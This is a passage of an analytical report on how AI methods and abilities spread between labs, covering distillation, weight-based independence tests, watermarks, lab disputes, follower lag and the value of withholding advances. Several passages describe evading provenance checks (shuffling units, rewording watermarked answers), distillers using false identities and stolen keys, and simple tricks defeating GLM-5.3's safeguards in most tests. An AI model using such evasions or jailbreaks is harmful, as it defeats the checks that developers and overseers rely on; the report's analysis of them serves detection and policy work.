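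The claim about protected knowledge is the hardest to defend for any single answer. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in the output, and US copyright doesn't cover text that a machine wrote without a human author. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering. A very large collection of answers may be different. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a hacker had used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court ruled that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could cite this case, but the quotes reproduced part of the database, while Claude's answers don't contain its weights and mostly don't contain its training data.

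The case for improper access is much stronger against some distillers than others. Anthropic says that the resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and other customers' stolen access keys. That is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. A customer who signs up honestly, pays the bill and then trains a competing model has only broken a promise not to do so, which companies seldom enforced. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but no company acted against them. Someone who trains on answers that other people have posted online may have made no such promise.

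In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. By that reasoning, a company that trains a model on a rival's outputs could be liable for how it obtained those outputs but not for training on them.

Whether distillation counts as theft depends partly on what the owner loses. Anthropic still has Claude after Alibaba has distilled it, whereas the owner of a stolen car no longer has the car. Defenders of the charge reply that a trade secret is valuable because others lack it, and that Anthropic spent heavily on abilities its rivals then got for little money. But a company also loses its lead when a rival reads its papers or makes the same discovery, and nobody calls that theft. The loss that matters is the part of Anthropic's lead that distillation removed, which depends on how much sooner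 the rival's model became good than it would have without Claude's outputs.

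## How to tell which mechanism was at work

Two companies can have the same training method because one learned it from the other, because both learned it from someone else, or because each worked it out alone. Their models may look equally alike in all three cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell which one happened.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have faced this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute. In 65 of them, husbands lived permanently with their wives' families. If customs combined at random, about nine of those 65 would also have required a husband and his in-laws to avoid each other, but Tylor found 14. He took this as evidence that the two customs were causally connected. The statistician Francis Galton, who was present, asked how many of the societies had developed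 their customs independently. If five of the 14 had copied both customs from their neighbours, the excess would disappear.

Counting the AI developers that use a method can overstate how many discovered it independently, because some may have copied it from others. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Suppose that ten companies, including DeepSeek, train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. If eight of the other nine adopted the method after reading DeepSeek's paper, at most two companies found it for themselves, and the ten should not be counted as ten separate judgements that it works.

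### Telling copying from coincidence

Timing can rule out copying, since nobody can copy work that doesn't exist yet. Release dates are a poor guide, though, because labs can delay announcements, as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher. Investigators need dates for the work itself, from notebooks, code histories or training logs. These records also contain the false starts that someone copying a finished method could have skipped.

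A copier must also have had access to the method. Access is weak evidence of copying if the method was in a public paper, and much stronger evidence if it was in a document that only six people had opened.

A shared feature is stronger evidence that one developer followed another when the feature is arbitrary. Two developers that both shrink the KV cache may only have faced the same memory shortage. But DeepSeek and Zhipu both compressed each token's keys and values into exactly 576 numbers. Other sizes would probably have worked about as well, so one probably followed the other.

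Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. Some mapmakers have put invented streets on their maps to catch copiers, and scholars of medieval manuscripts trace errors to work out which scribe copied from which. If a developer trained a similar model at the learning rate misprinted in EleutherAI's paper, 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, it very likely got the number from that paper. The absence of shared mistakes is weaker evidence against copying, since a competent copier corrects them.

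### Who sees what, and who has reason to misreport it

| Mechanism | Who can observe it | What record it leaves | Who gains by claiming or denying it | Which way counts err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | A dated release, but seldom a trace of who used it | Authors gain credit for influence; a thief can cite a paper as cover | High, as a cause of later work |
| Replication | The replicator, and others if it publishes | Training logs, benchmark comparisons | Small developers gain credit; large ones prefer to look original | Low, since failures and private successes stay hidden |
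| Incremental research | The developer and readers of its reports | Citations, code histories | Developers gain by stressing what they changed | High, since the label fits nearly everything |
| Distillation | The teacher's owner sees requests; the student's developer sees training data | Account logs, stored answers | The owner gains by alleging it, the student's developer by denying it | Either way: resellers hide some of it, and ordinary use can look like it |
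| Leak | Everyone, once the file is public | The file | The owner gains by calling the file old or unimportant | Low for ideas, fairly accurate for weights |
| Theft and espionage | The thief, and the victim if it notices | Access logs, sometimes a court case | Victims may hide a breach, or blame one for a rival's success | Low |
| Extortion | The two parties | Threats and payments, usually private | Both may gain by silence | Low |
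| Departing employees | The new employer | Job dates and downloads, seldom conversations | The old employer gains by alleging misuse, the new one by denying it | Low |
| Multiple discovery | Nobody, without both sides' records | Dated work on each side | The accused gains by claiming it | High among accused companies, low among secret projects |

These biases make publication look more important than it is. If a company publishes a method in January and a rival releases something similar in June, observers can see both dates and tend to assume that one led to the other. They can't see whether the rival had started the previous autumn, or whether an engineer had brought the idea from a former job. Thefts are documented only when somebody notices and discloses them.

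An accused company nearly always says that it worked independently. This is weak evidence, because a company that had copied would say the same.

### How far one record should change an opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to quantify such evidence. It multiplies the odds someone held beforehand by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

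Take some invented numbers as an illustration. An investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3 that an accused company found a method independently, which is a probability of 25%. The company then produces a dated record of earlier work on the method. The investigator thinks that 60% of independent discoverers could produce a record like this, but only 10% of copiers, so the likelihood ratio is six:

(1 : 3) × 6 = 6 : 3 = 2 : 1

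The probability that the company worked independently has risen to 67%. That is a large change, but there is still a one in three chance that it copied.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. A large laboratory runs thousands of experiments and may well be able to find an old one that resembles a rival's method. If 30% of copiers could do so, the ratio would be only two and the odds would be 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. A record that the company published at the time is therefore stronger evidence than one it selects after the accusation. DeepSeek's paper on GRPO came out seven months before o1, so it is the stronger kind of evidence.

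Investigators can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose an engineer rereads the old record and then testifies to having done the work. Multiplying the odds by six again would raise them to 12 to 1, but the testimony adds almost nothing because it came from the record.

### Testing the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can learn much more. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests of whether two models started training from separate sets of random numbers.

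The tests work because the units within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output exactly the same. Two networks trained from separate random starts may both develop a unit that responds to French words, but it might be the 17th unit in one and the 4,052nd in the other. If someone trains a finished model further, each unit usually stays where it was.

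The main test measures how similar each unit's weights in one model are to those of every unit in the matching layer of the other. It then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the one in the same position, whereas the pairing looks random if the models are unrelated. The test converts the strength of this pattern in each layer into a *p-value*, the probability that unrelated models would produce a pattern at least as strong, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

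Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, which make 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-values were negligible, often too small for the computer's standard number format. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave ordinary p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. The researchers also tested the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 and confirmed that it came from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

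The p-values are exact only if the starting weights have no built-in order and the training method treats all the units in a layer alike. Common training methods meet the second condition, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. The test requires no assumptions about how the other model was trained, so a developer can check a suspected copy without trusting its maker.

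When the assumptions hold, the investigator sets the rate of false accusations by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 5%, someone who compared a new model with 1,000 unrelated ones would wrongly flag about 50. Real descendants gave such small p-values that the test would have caught them even at a threshold of one in a billion. The rate of missed cases is harder to know. The test missed none of the 69 related pairs, but these are far from 69 separate trials, because each of the 21 models appears in 20 of the 210 pairs.

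Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after training, which defeats this test without changing the model's output. The researchers therefore designed a second test for layers in which each unit has two sets of weights, one of which controls how much of the other's signal gets through. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling alters both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The test also works on models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used as a starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still found the connection after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch.

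This tougher test has a good record but no mathematical guarantee. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. The researchers also trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the starting numbers and the order of the text. Comparing them at four stages gave results of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would count as a positive at the usual 5% threshold, which is another reason to use a much stricter one.

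Neither test can detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if one then trained on the other's answers. A model trained from a fresh start with a stolen method would also count as independent. Both tests require the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use them to compare two closed models.

### Testing the outputs

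Comparing what two models write is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' predictions differed and found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed from Llama 2 more than some unrelated models did. Further training can change a model's behaviour greatly, and unrelated models trained on similar text learn to predict similar words.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of a model's training text. A model gives slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training than to text from early on. The developer trained the model on the text in a random order and knows that order. If a suspect model also gives higher probabilities to the later text, it must descend from the same training run, because an unrelated model would not show that pattern. The test was applied to more than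 40 models made by further training from two open families, and gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

That test requires the original developer's training data, so in practice only that developer could run it. Another version checks whether a piece of text came from a particular model. It could expose distillation if the rival published its training data, but few developers do. It also requires either a great deal of text or several retrained versions of the original model, and both are expensive.

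An owner can prepare to detect distillation by adding a *watermark* to its model's answers, a slight bias in word choice that follows a secret rule. A student that learns from the answers picks up some of the bias. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that they could detect this bias in an open-weight student when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. But the owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, and a distiller may remove much of it by having another model reword the answers.

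When asked what it is, a model sometimes gives another company's name. People often treat this as a sign of distillation, but it is only weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT soon after its release in December 2024, and many people took this as proof that it had been distilled. But a year earlier, Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, had identified itself as a model from the Chinese company Baidu. A model can pick up "I am ChatGPT" from web pages by accident, and a careful distiller would delete such phrases from the answers it had collected.

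### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights. HonestAGI also found a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

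The next day Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed the model independently, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

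The copyright notice is the sort of arbitrary detail that shows copying, but it shows only that Huawei copied code. Huawei more or less admits this, and Alibaba's licence allows it. The same licence would have let Huawei train Qwen's weights further, as long as it gave credit. The accusation was damaging mainly because Huawei had presented Pangu as proof that a company could train a competitive model from scratch on Chinese chips.

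The correlation does concern the weights, but 0.927 isn't an error rate, so readers also need to know how often unrelated models score that high. A network's layer statistics may follow similar patterns whenever developers use similar designs and training methods. An employee with inside knowledge would be a good witness, but one who has left on bad terms has a motive to exaggerate, and few outsiders could check the story.

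This should be the easiest dispute of its kind to settle, because both companies published their weights. Anyone with enough computing power could apply the test that works across different designs, comparing Qwen's layers with each of Pangu's experts in case Huawei had copied one layer into several of them. Huawei could also release versions of the model saved early in training. If the model started from random numbers, the earliest versions should produce gibberish.

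### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. A week later Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* by Chow (2026) reports that the allegation centred on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* by Shen (2026) quotes several specialists who called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and complained that officials had offered no justification.

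Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied with an argument about timing. Xian wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

This is a good reason to think that Fable contributed nothing to K3's design or to most of its pre-training, which would have taken months. But distillation usually comes near the end of training and can be quick. Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1 was about 4 billion tokens. If K3 used 50 billion weights per token, an illustrative figure, one pass over that text would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The 992 chips on which Meta trained OPT-175B could have done that in under two and a half hours. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, collecting the text would take 400,000 exchanges. Anthropic later attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, or about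 250,000 a day, so 400,000 would have been less than two days' traffic.

Xian's dates also leave out June, when customers were already using Fable before Anthropic disabled it on the Commerce Department's orders. And Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic had accused it of doing in February.

If Anthropic's records are right, Moonshot collected many answers from Claude in the months around K3's launch. The records don't show that Moonshot trained K3 on those answers, or that any of them came from Fable. Moonshot itself developed K3's unusual attention design from earlier published work, and could not have learned it from Claude's answers. It could still have used Claude's answers to refine the network it had designed.

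The best evidence of whether K3 was distilled from Fable is the text that Moonshot used in K3's later training. An auditor trusted by both companies could search it for long passages that match the answers in Anthropic's logs, without showing either company the other's files. Finding no matches would be less conclusive than finding some, because Moonshot could have reworded the answers or used Claude only to grade its own model's attempts. Comparing the two models' weights would not answer the question, because the comparison would classify a distilled model as independent.

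### Anthropic's enzymes and the Copenhagen team

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system, whose function is still unknown, contains a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA segments. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

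Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team hadn't published its findings but had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Mestre as saying that the team was "aware of these repeats more than one year ago" and feared that Anthropic had used its information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

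Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and says he can't prove it, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than Anthropic suggested. The know-how could therefore have come from the model's training, from the biologists who set up the search, or from neither.

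Anthropic has unusually detailed records of Claude's search for new enzyme systems. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* by Constantin (2026) reports that the team gave Claude a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

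*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites these transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the system by examining its DNA. The researchers also traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent noticed the pattern during the search, but much weaker evidence about what the model had learned beforehand. If the Copenhagen drafts had been in its training data, they might only have made it slightly more inclined to spend longer on this kind of virus, and the transcript could look the same.

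The resemblance between the two findings doesn't show which mechanism was at work either, because both teams were looking at DNA from the same kinds of viruses, and that DNA does contain the repeats. A shared arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence. The Copenhagen team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large "jumbo" viruses that carry them. If an agent had used that name, or repeated an error from one of Mestre's drafts, it would be hard to explain as coincidence. No such detail has come to light.

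Other biologists may also have been close. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes said that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas remarked that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They could have known where to look without hearing of the Copenhagen work. Publishing the exact brief and the complete transcripts would show how much these biologists steered the search.

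Mestre's dated drafts could show whether his team saw the repeats first, but not whether Claude learned of them from the team. To find that out, someone would have to check the training data of Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, for text from the Copenhagen accounts. If Anthropic's firm denial is accurate, the check would find nothing, but it is still worth doing because in August 2025 the company announced terms that let it train on consumers' chats with their permission. The team's account settings and the dates when it first described the repeats to Claude are therefore relevant too.

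Anthropic could also rerun the search with a model that it trained before the team had mentioned the repeats. If that model picked out the same system, Claude evidently didn't need the drafts. A failure would be inconclusive, because the older model might just be less capable. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* reports that the team had been using Anthropic's models regularly for three years. A model old enough to predate all of those conversations might be far too weak to find the system.

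## How the mechanisms compare, and what closing one of them does

A developer that wants what a rival has can often choose between several routes, which differ in how much it learns along the way.

| Mechanism | Speed | Cost to the recipient | What the recipient gains | Ability to build further | Compute and skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Hours or days after release | Almost nothing | A finished model | Can adapt it, but not make the next one | Chips to run it, modest skill |
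| Reading published methods | Days to read, months to apply | Low, apart from training | A method, often with details missing | Good, since later models can use it too | Training chips and a skilled team |
| Replication | Months once work starts | High | A similar model and experience of making it | Good | Nearly as much as the original, less with newer chips |
| Incremental research | Months | High | A different, perhaps better, model | Very good | As for replication, plus experiments |
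| Distillation | Days or weeks | Low | Only the abilities that the answers cover | Weak, since each new ability needs new answers | A good model to start from, moderate compute |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Immediate once copied | Low, apart from legal risk | A finished model | As with published weights | Chips to run it; great skill for a break-in, none for a leak |
| Stolen insights | Minutes to pass on, months to apply | Low, apart from legal risk | An idea, often without the tacit knowledge | Good | Training chips and a skilled team |
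| Hiring a rival's researchers | Months | Salaries, sometimes in the millions | Ideas and tacit knowledge | Very good | Training chips |
| Extortion | Unknown, for lack of public cases | Unknown | Whatever the holder hands over | Depends on what that is | As for stolen weights or insights |
| Independent discovery | Months to years, hard to predict | The full cost of the research | A method that the discoverer understands | Very good | The most of any route |

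The quick routes mostly give the recipient a finished model, while the slower ones let the recipient learn how to make the next one. A finished model is soon out of date. For example, someone who copied Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out in September 2026 would have been a version behind by mid-November.

Developers also combine routes. Moonshot refined other researchers' attention designs, ran its own reinforcement learning and, according to Anthropic, collected answers from Claude.

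### How far behind the followers are

All the routes together determine how long followers take to reach a level the leaders have already reached. Several groups measured this lag in 2026, and their results ranged from six weeks to ten months.

Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own Capabilities Index, which gives more credit for harder benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied both indexes to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, recorded when a closed model first passed each step in score, usually 5%, and how much later an open one did. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

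Two other measurements cover only hacking skills. They come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date in 2026 | Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | Best open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
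| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 | CAISI |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 | CAISI |
| May | Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| May | Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 | scaling01 |
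| July | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 5 | scaling01 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking version of Epoch's index | 6–7 | Mantell and Stewart |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 | Raschka |
| December | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 6 | Raschka |

Every named follower in the table is Chinese except Amazon's Ergo. Restricting the May analysis to Chinese open models barely changed its results from mid-2024 onward.

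Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks its developer had picked and eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which no outside developer could have trained on. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so private tests are probably the better guide. They may exaggerate the lag a little, though, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers rather than the developer's, and those servers sometimes run them badly.

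A lag measured on release day will also look shorter than one measured a month later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the model it matched had changed.

Trends also depend on the test. The May analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, but UK AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed from 6–10 months during 2025. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) got the date in its title by extending the trend of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until the gap reached zero. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December the gap was still three months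 by Raschka's figure, which came from a different index by the same company.

These figures all measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the followers are now. Someone preparing for the spread of today's best models needs to know how long followers will take to match them, which nobody can measure yet. scaling01 predicted that Moonshot or Zhipu would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after its announcement, although Kimi K3 was only five months behind on the same index.

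### Why a lag doesn't reveal its cause

People often take a short lag as evidence of copying. Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on coding benchmarks but did poorly on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treated the hacking result as support for the accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models.

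A company that had collected mostly coding answers from Claude might well end up with such a model, but so might one that had done all its own training and concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for the moment when Chinese models began improving unusually fast, and found one between August and October 2025. But scaling01 doubted the method and listed other explanations. Following is easier than leading, and developers can train specifically for the skills that popular indexes reward. Looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies could also mislead.

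Leaders' release dates also affect the measured lag. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a leader holds back a finished model for six weeks, its rivals' measured lag shrinks by six weeks even though they have learned nothing new.

Chips alone don't explain the differences either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet its open model was about twice as far behind the best closed models as Moonshot's was. Amazon may not have tried to match those models.

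### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a developer could keep up with rivals that have ten times its compute. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The smaller developer could invent better methods faster than its rivals, replicate theirs, or train on their models' outputs.

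Each of these mechanisms narrows the gap between developers only if it helps the smaller one proportionally more. Suppose company A has 100 units of compute and company B has 10. If a published method makes training three times as efficient for both, A can do what previously took 300 units and B what took 30, so B still has a tenth of A's effective compute. If only B gets the threefold gain, by distilling A's model, it has the equivalent of 30 units to A's 100.

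The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods and more chips together multiply each company's effective compute by ten every year. B is then 12 months behind. The shared method leaves it 12 months behind, while the private gain reduces the lag to

12 × log₁₀(10/3) ≈ 6.3 months

However, the shared method brings B to any fixed level of ability almost six months sooner. That matters to a government worried about hackers using B's model, but not to one worried only about who leads.

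Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers can out-invent larger ones. Scarcity does push smaller developers to try risky ideas that save compute, and a leader has more to lose when a very large training run fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

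Epoch AI is also sceptical about replication, partly because leaders can copy followers too. It cites research which found that a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when companies with similar technology spent 10% more on R&D. Epoch AI concedes that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but the effect looks much too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

Distillation most clearly favours the follower, because a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it, so a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

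One objection is that a developer can matter a great deal without leading the field. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite their handicap, and a six-month-old model can still do most of what customers or criminals want. Epoch AI itself notes that some developers may prefer to compete on price.

The tenfold figure is also an uncertain measure of research capacity. It covers all of a company's spending on compute, including compute used to serve customers, and Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, smuggle them or eventually make better ones at home.

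The handicap could get worse instead. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Companies with more chips can also run more AI agents on their own research, so their lead could grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

### A simple model of competing routes

Closing a route gains less time when others remain open. Suppose that a leader has a valuable training method and a rival could get it by reading a publication, by discovering it independently or by stealing it. If each were the only route, the average wait would be 8 months by publication, 18 by discovery and 36 by theft. Suppose also that each route's chance of success is the same every month and that the routes don't affect each other. Statisticians call such waiting times exponential, and the monthly rates simply add up:

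1/8 + 1/18 + 1/36 = 15/72

The expected wait is the inverse of this total, 72/15 or 4.8 months.

| Routes open to the rival | Total monthly rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, discovery and theft | 15/72 | 4.8 months |
| Publication and discovery | 13/72 | 5.5 months |
| Discovery and theft | 6/72 | 12 months |
| Discovery only | 4/72 | 18 months |

If the leader publishes its method, blocking theft gains it only 0.7 months, because the rival will probably read about the method first. Ending publication alone gains 7.2 months. Doing both gains 13.2 months, more than the two separate gains combined, because blocking theft adds six months once the leader has stopped publishing.

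Theft also becomes a more common source of the method when publication ends. Thieves are the first to obtain it in 2 cases out of 15 when all the routes are open, and in 2 out of 6 without publication, even if they try no harder. A rise in the share of know-how that rivals get by theft is therefore weak evidence that spying has increased.

The waiting times are invented, and the assumptions behind the formula often fail. A project's chance of success usually isn't the same every month, because researchers learn as they go. If each route took exactly its average time, the rival would wait 8 months with publication and 18 without it, and blocking theft would add no delay in either case. In the exponential version, blocking theft helps only because some thieves succeed unusually early.

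The routes also affect each other. A rival's researchers can use a stolen hint to choose which experiments to run, so blocking theft may also delay their own discovery of the method. A company short of good engineers will be slow to use a method obtained by any route.

The most serious problem is that the rival can respond. If the leader stops publishing and the rival doubles its monthly chance of stealing the method, the expected wait falls from 12 months to 9. If the rival also doubles its monthly chance of discovering the method, the wait falls to 6. Ending publication would then delay the rival by only 1.2 months instead of 7.2.

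Developers have responded this way before. Meta and BigScience did so when OpenAI withheld GPT-3, and Moonshot reportedly did so when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder.

Switching usually sets the rival back, since it would already have used the other route if that had been just as good. But the setback may be temporary. A rival that has to replace another company's answers with its own research could end up better at research.

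Switching to another route is harder when several routes and inputs are restricted at once. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under chip export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Concentrating on one route can also weaken defences against the others. Toner warned Congress that fighting distillation could divert resources from preventing break-ins, and that stricter filters would block some legitimate customers. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

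### Whether withholding is futile

Some people argue that a developer achieves nothing by withholding an advance, because others will soon find it anyway. This is true only if other groups are working on the same problem, they are close to solving it without help, and a short delay matters very little.

Other groups are usually working on the problems that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis separately, and DeepSeek and Moonshot released similar reasoning models on the same day. It is much harder to know how close the other groups are. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 had a range of 1 to 18 months. Another company's discovery also doesn't help a particular rival if the company that made it keeps it secret too.

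Even when a similar advance follows quickly, the delay can be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) credits the programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious hackers had a comparable model. About five months after the announcement, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 provided similar abilities. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the company's simulated tests.

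Fasano and colleagues were assessing their own employer's decision. Finding a vulnerability also doesn't fix it, and Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Defenders outside Project Glasswing had to wait for a model of their own. Still, the delay had some value, because five months was long enough for some defenders to do a great deal.

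The case is harder to make for a training method, because outsiders have nothing to repair. Delaying its spread helps only if the leader or a government uses the time well.

### Whether the cost of compute makes openness safe

Another argument for publishing is that the main obstacle for others is compute. On this view, letting criminals and small groups read the papers does little harm, because they could never afford to train a leading model. EleutherAI failed to match GPT-3 because it lacked chips, which supports this argument.

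The argument depends on published know-how being useless without a large training budget, which is broadly true of pre-training methods but false of finished weights. UK AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost around $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed no more than about a third of the attack on average, but Kimi K3 later completed all of it in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

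The argument also assumes that the barrier will last, although better methods lower it every year.

The need for compute therefore protects the leaders' position much better than it protects the public from misuse. Building the world's best model takes a great many chips, but an attack on a hospital may require only a rented server and a downloaded model.

### What people gain from openness

The better case for openness rests on its benefits. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that outside developers would improve them. Examining a model requires access to its weights, as it did in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu.

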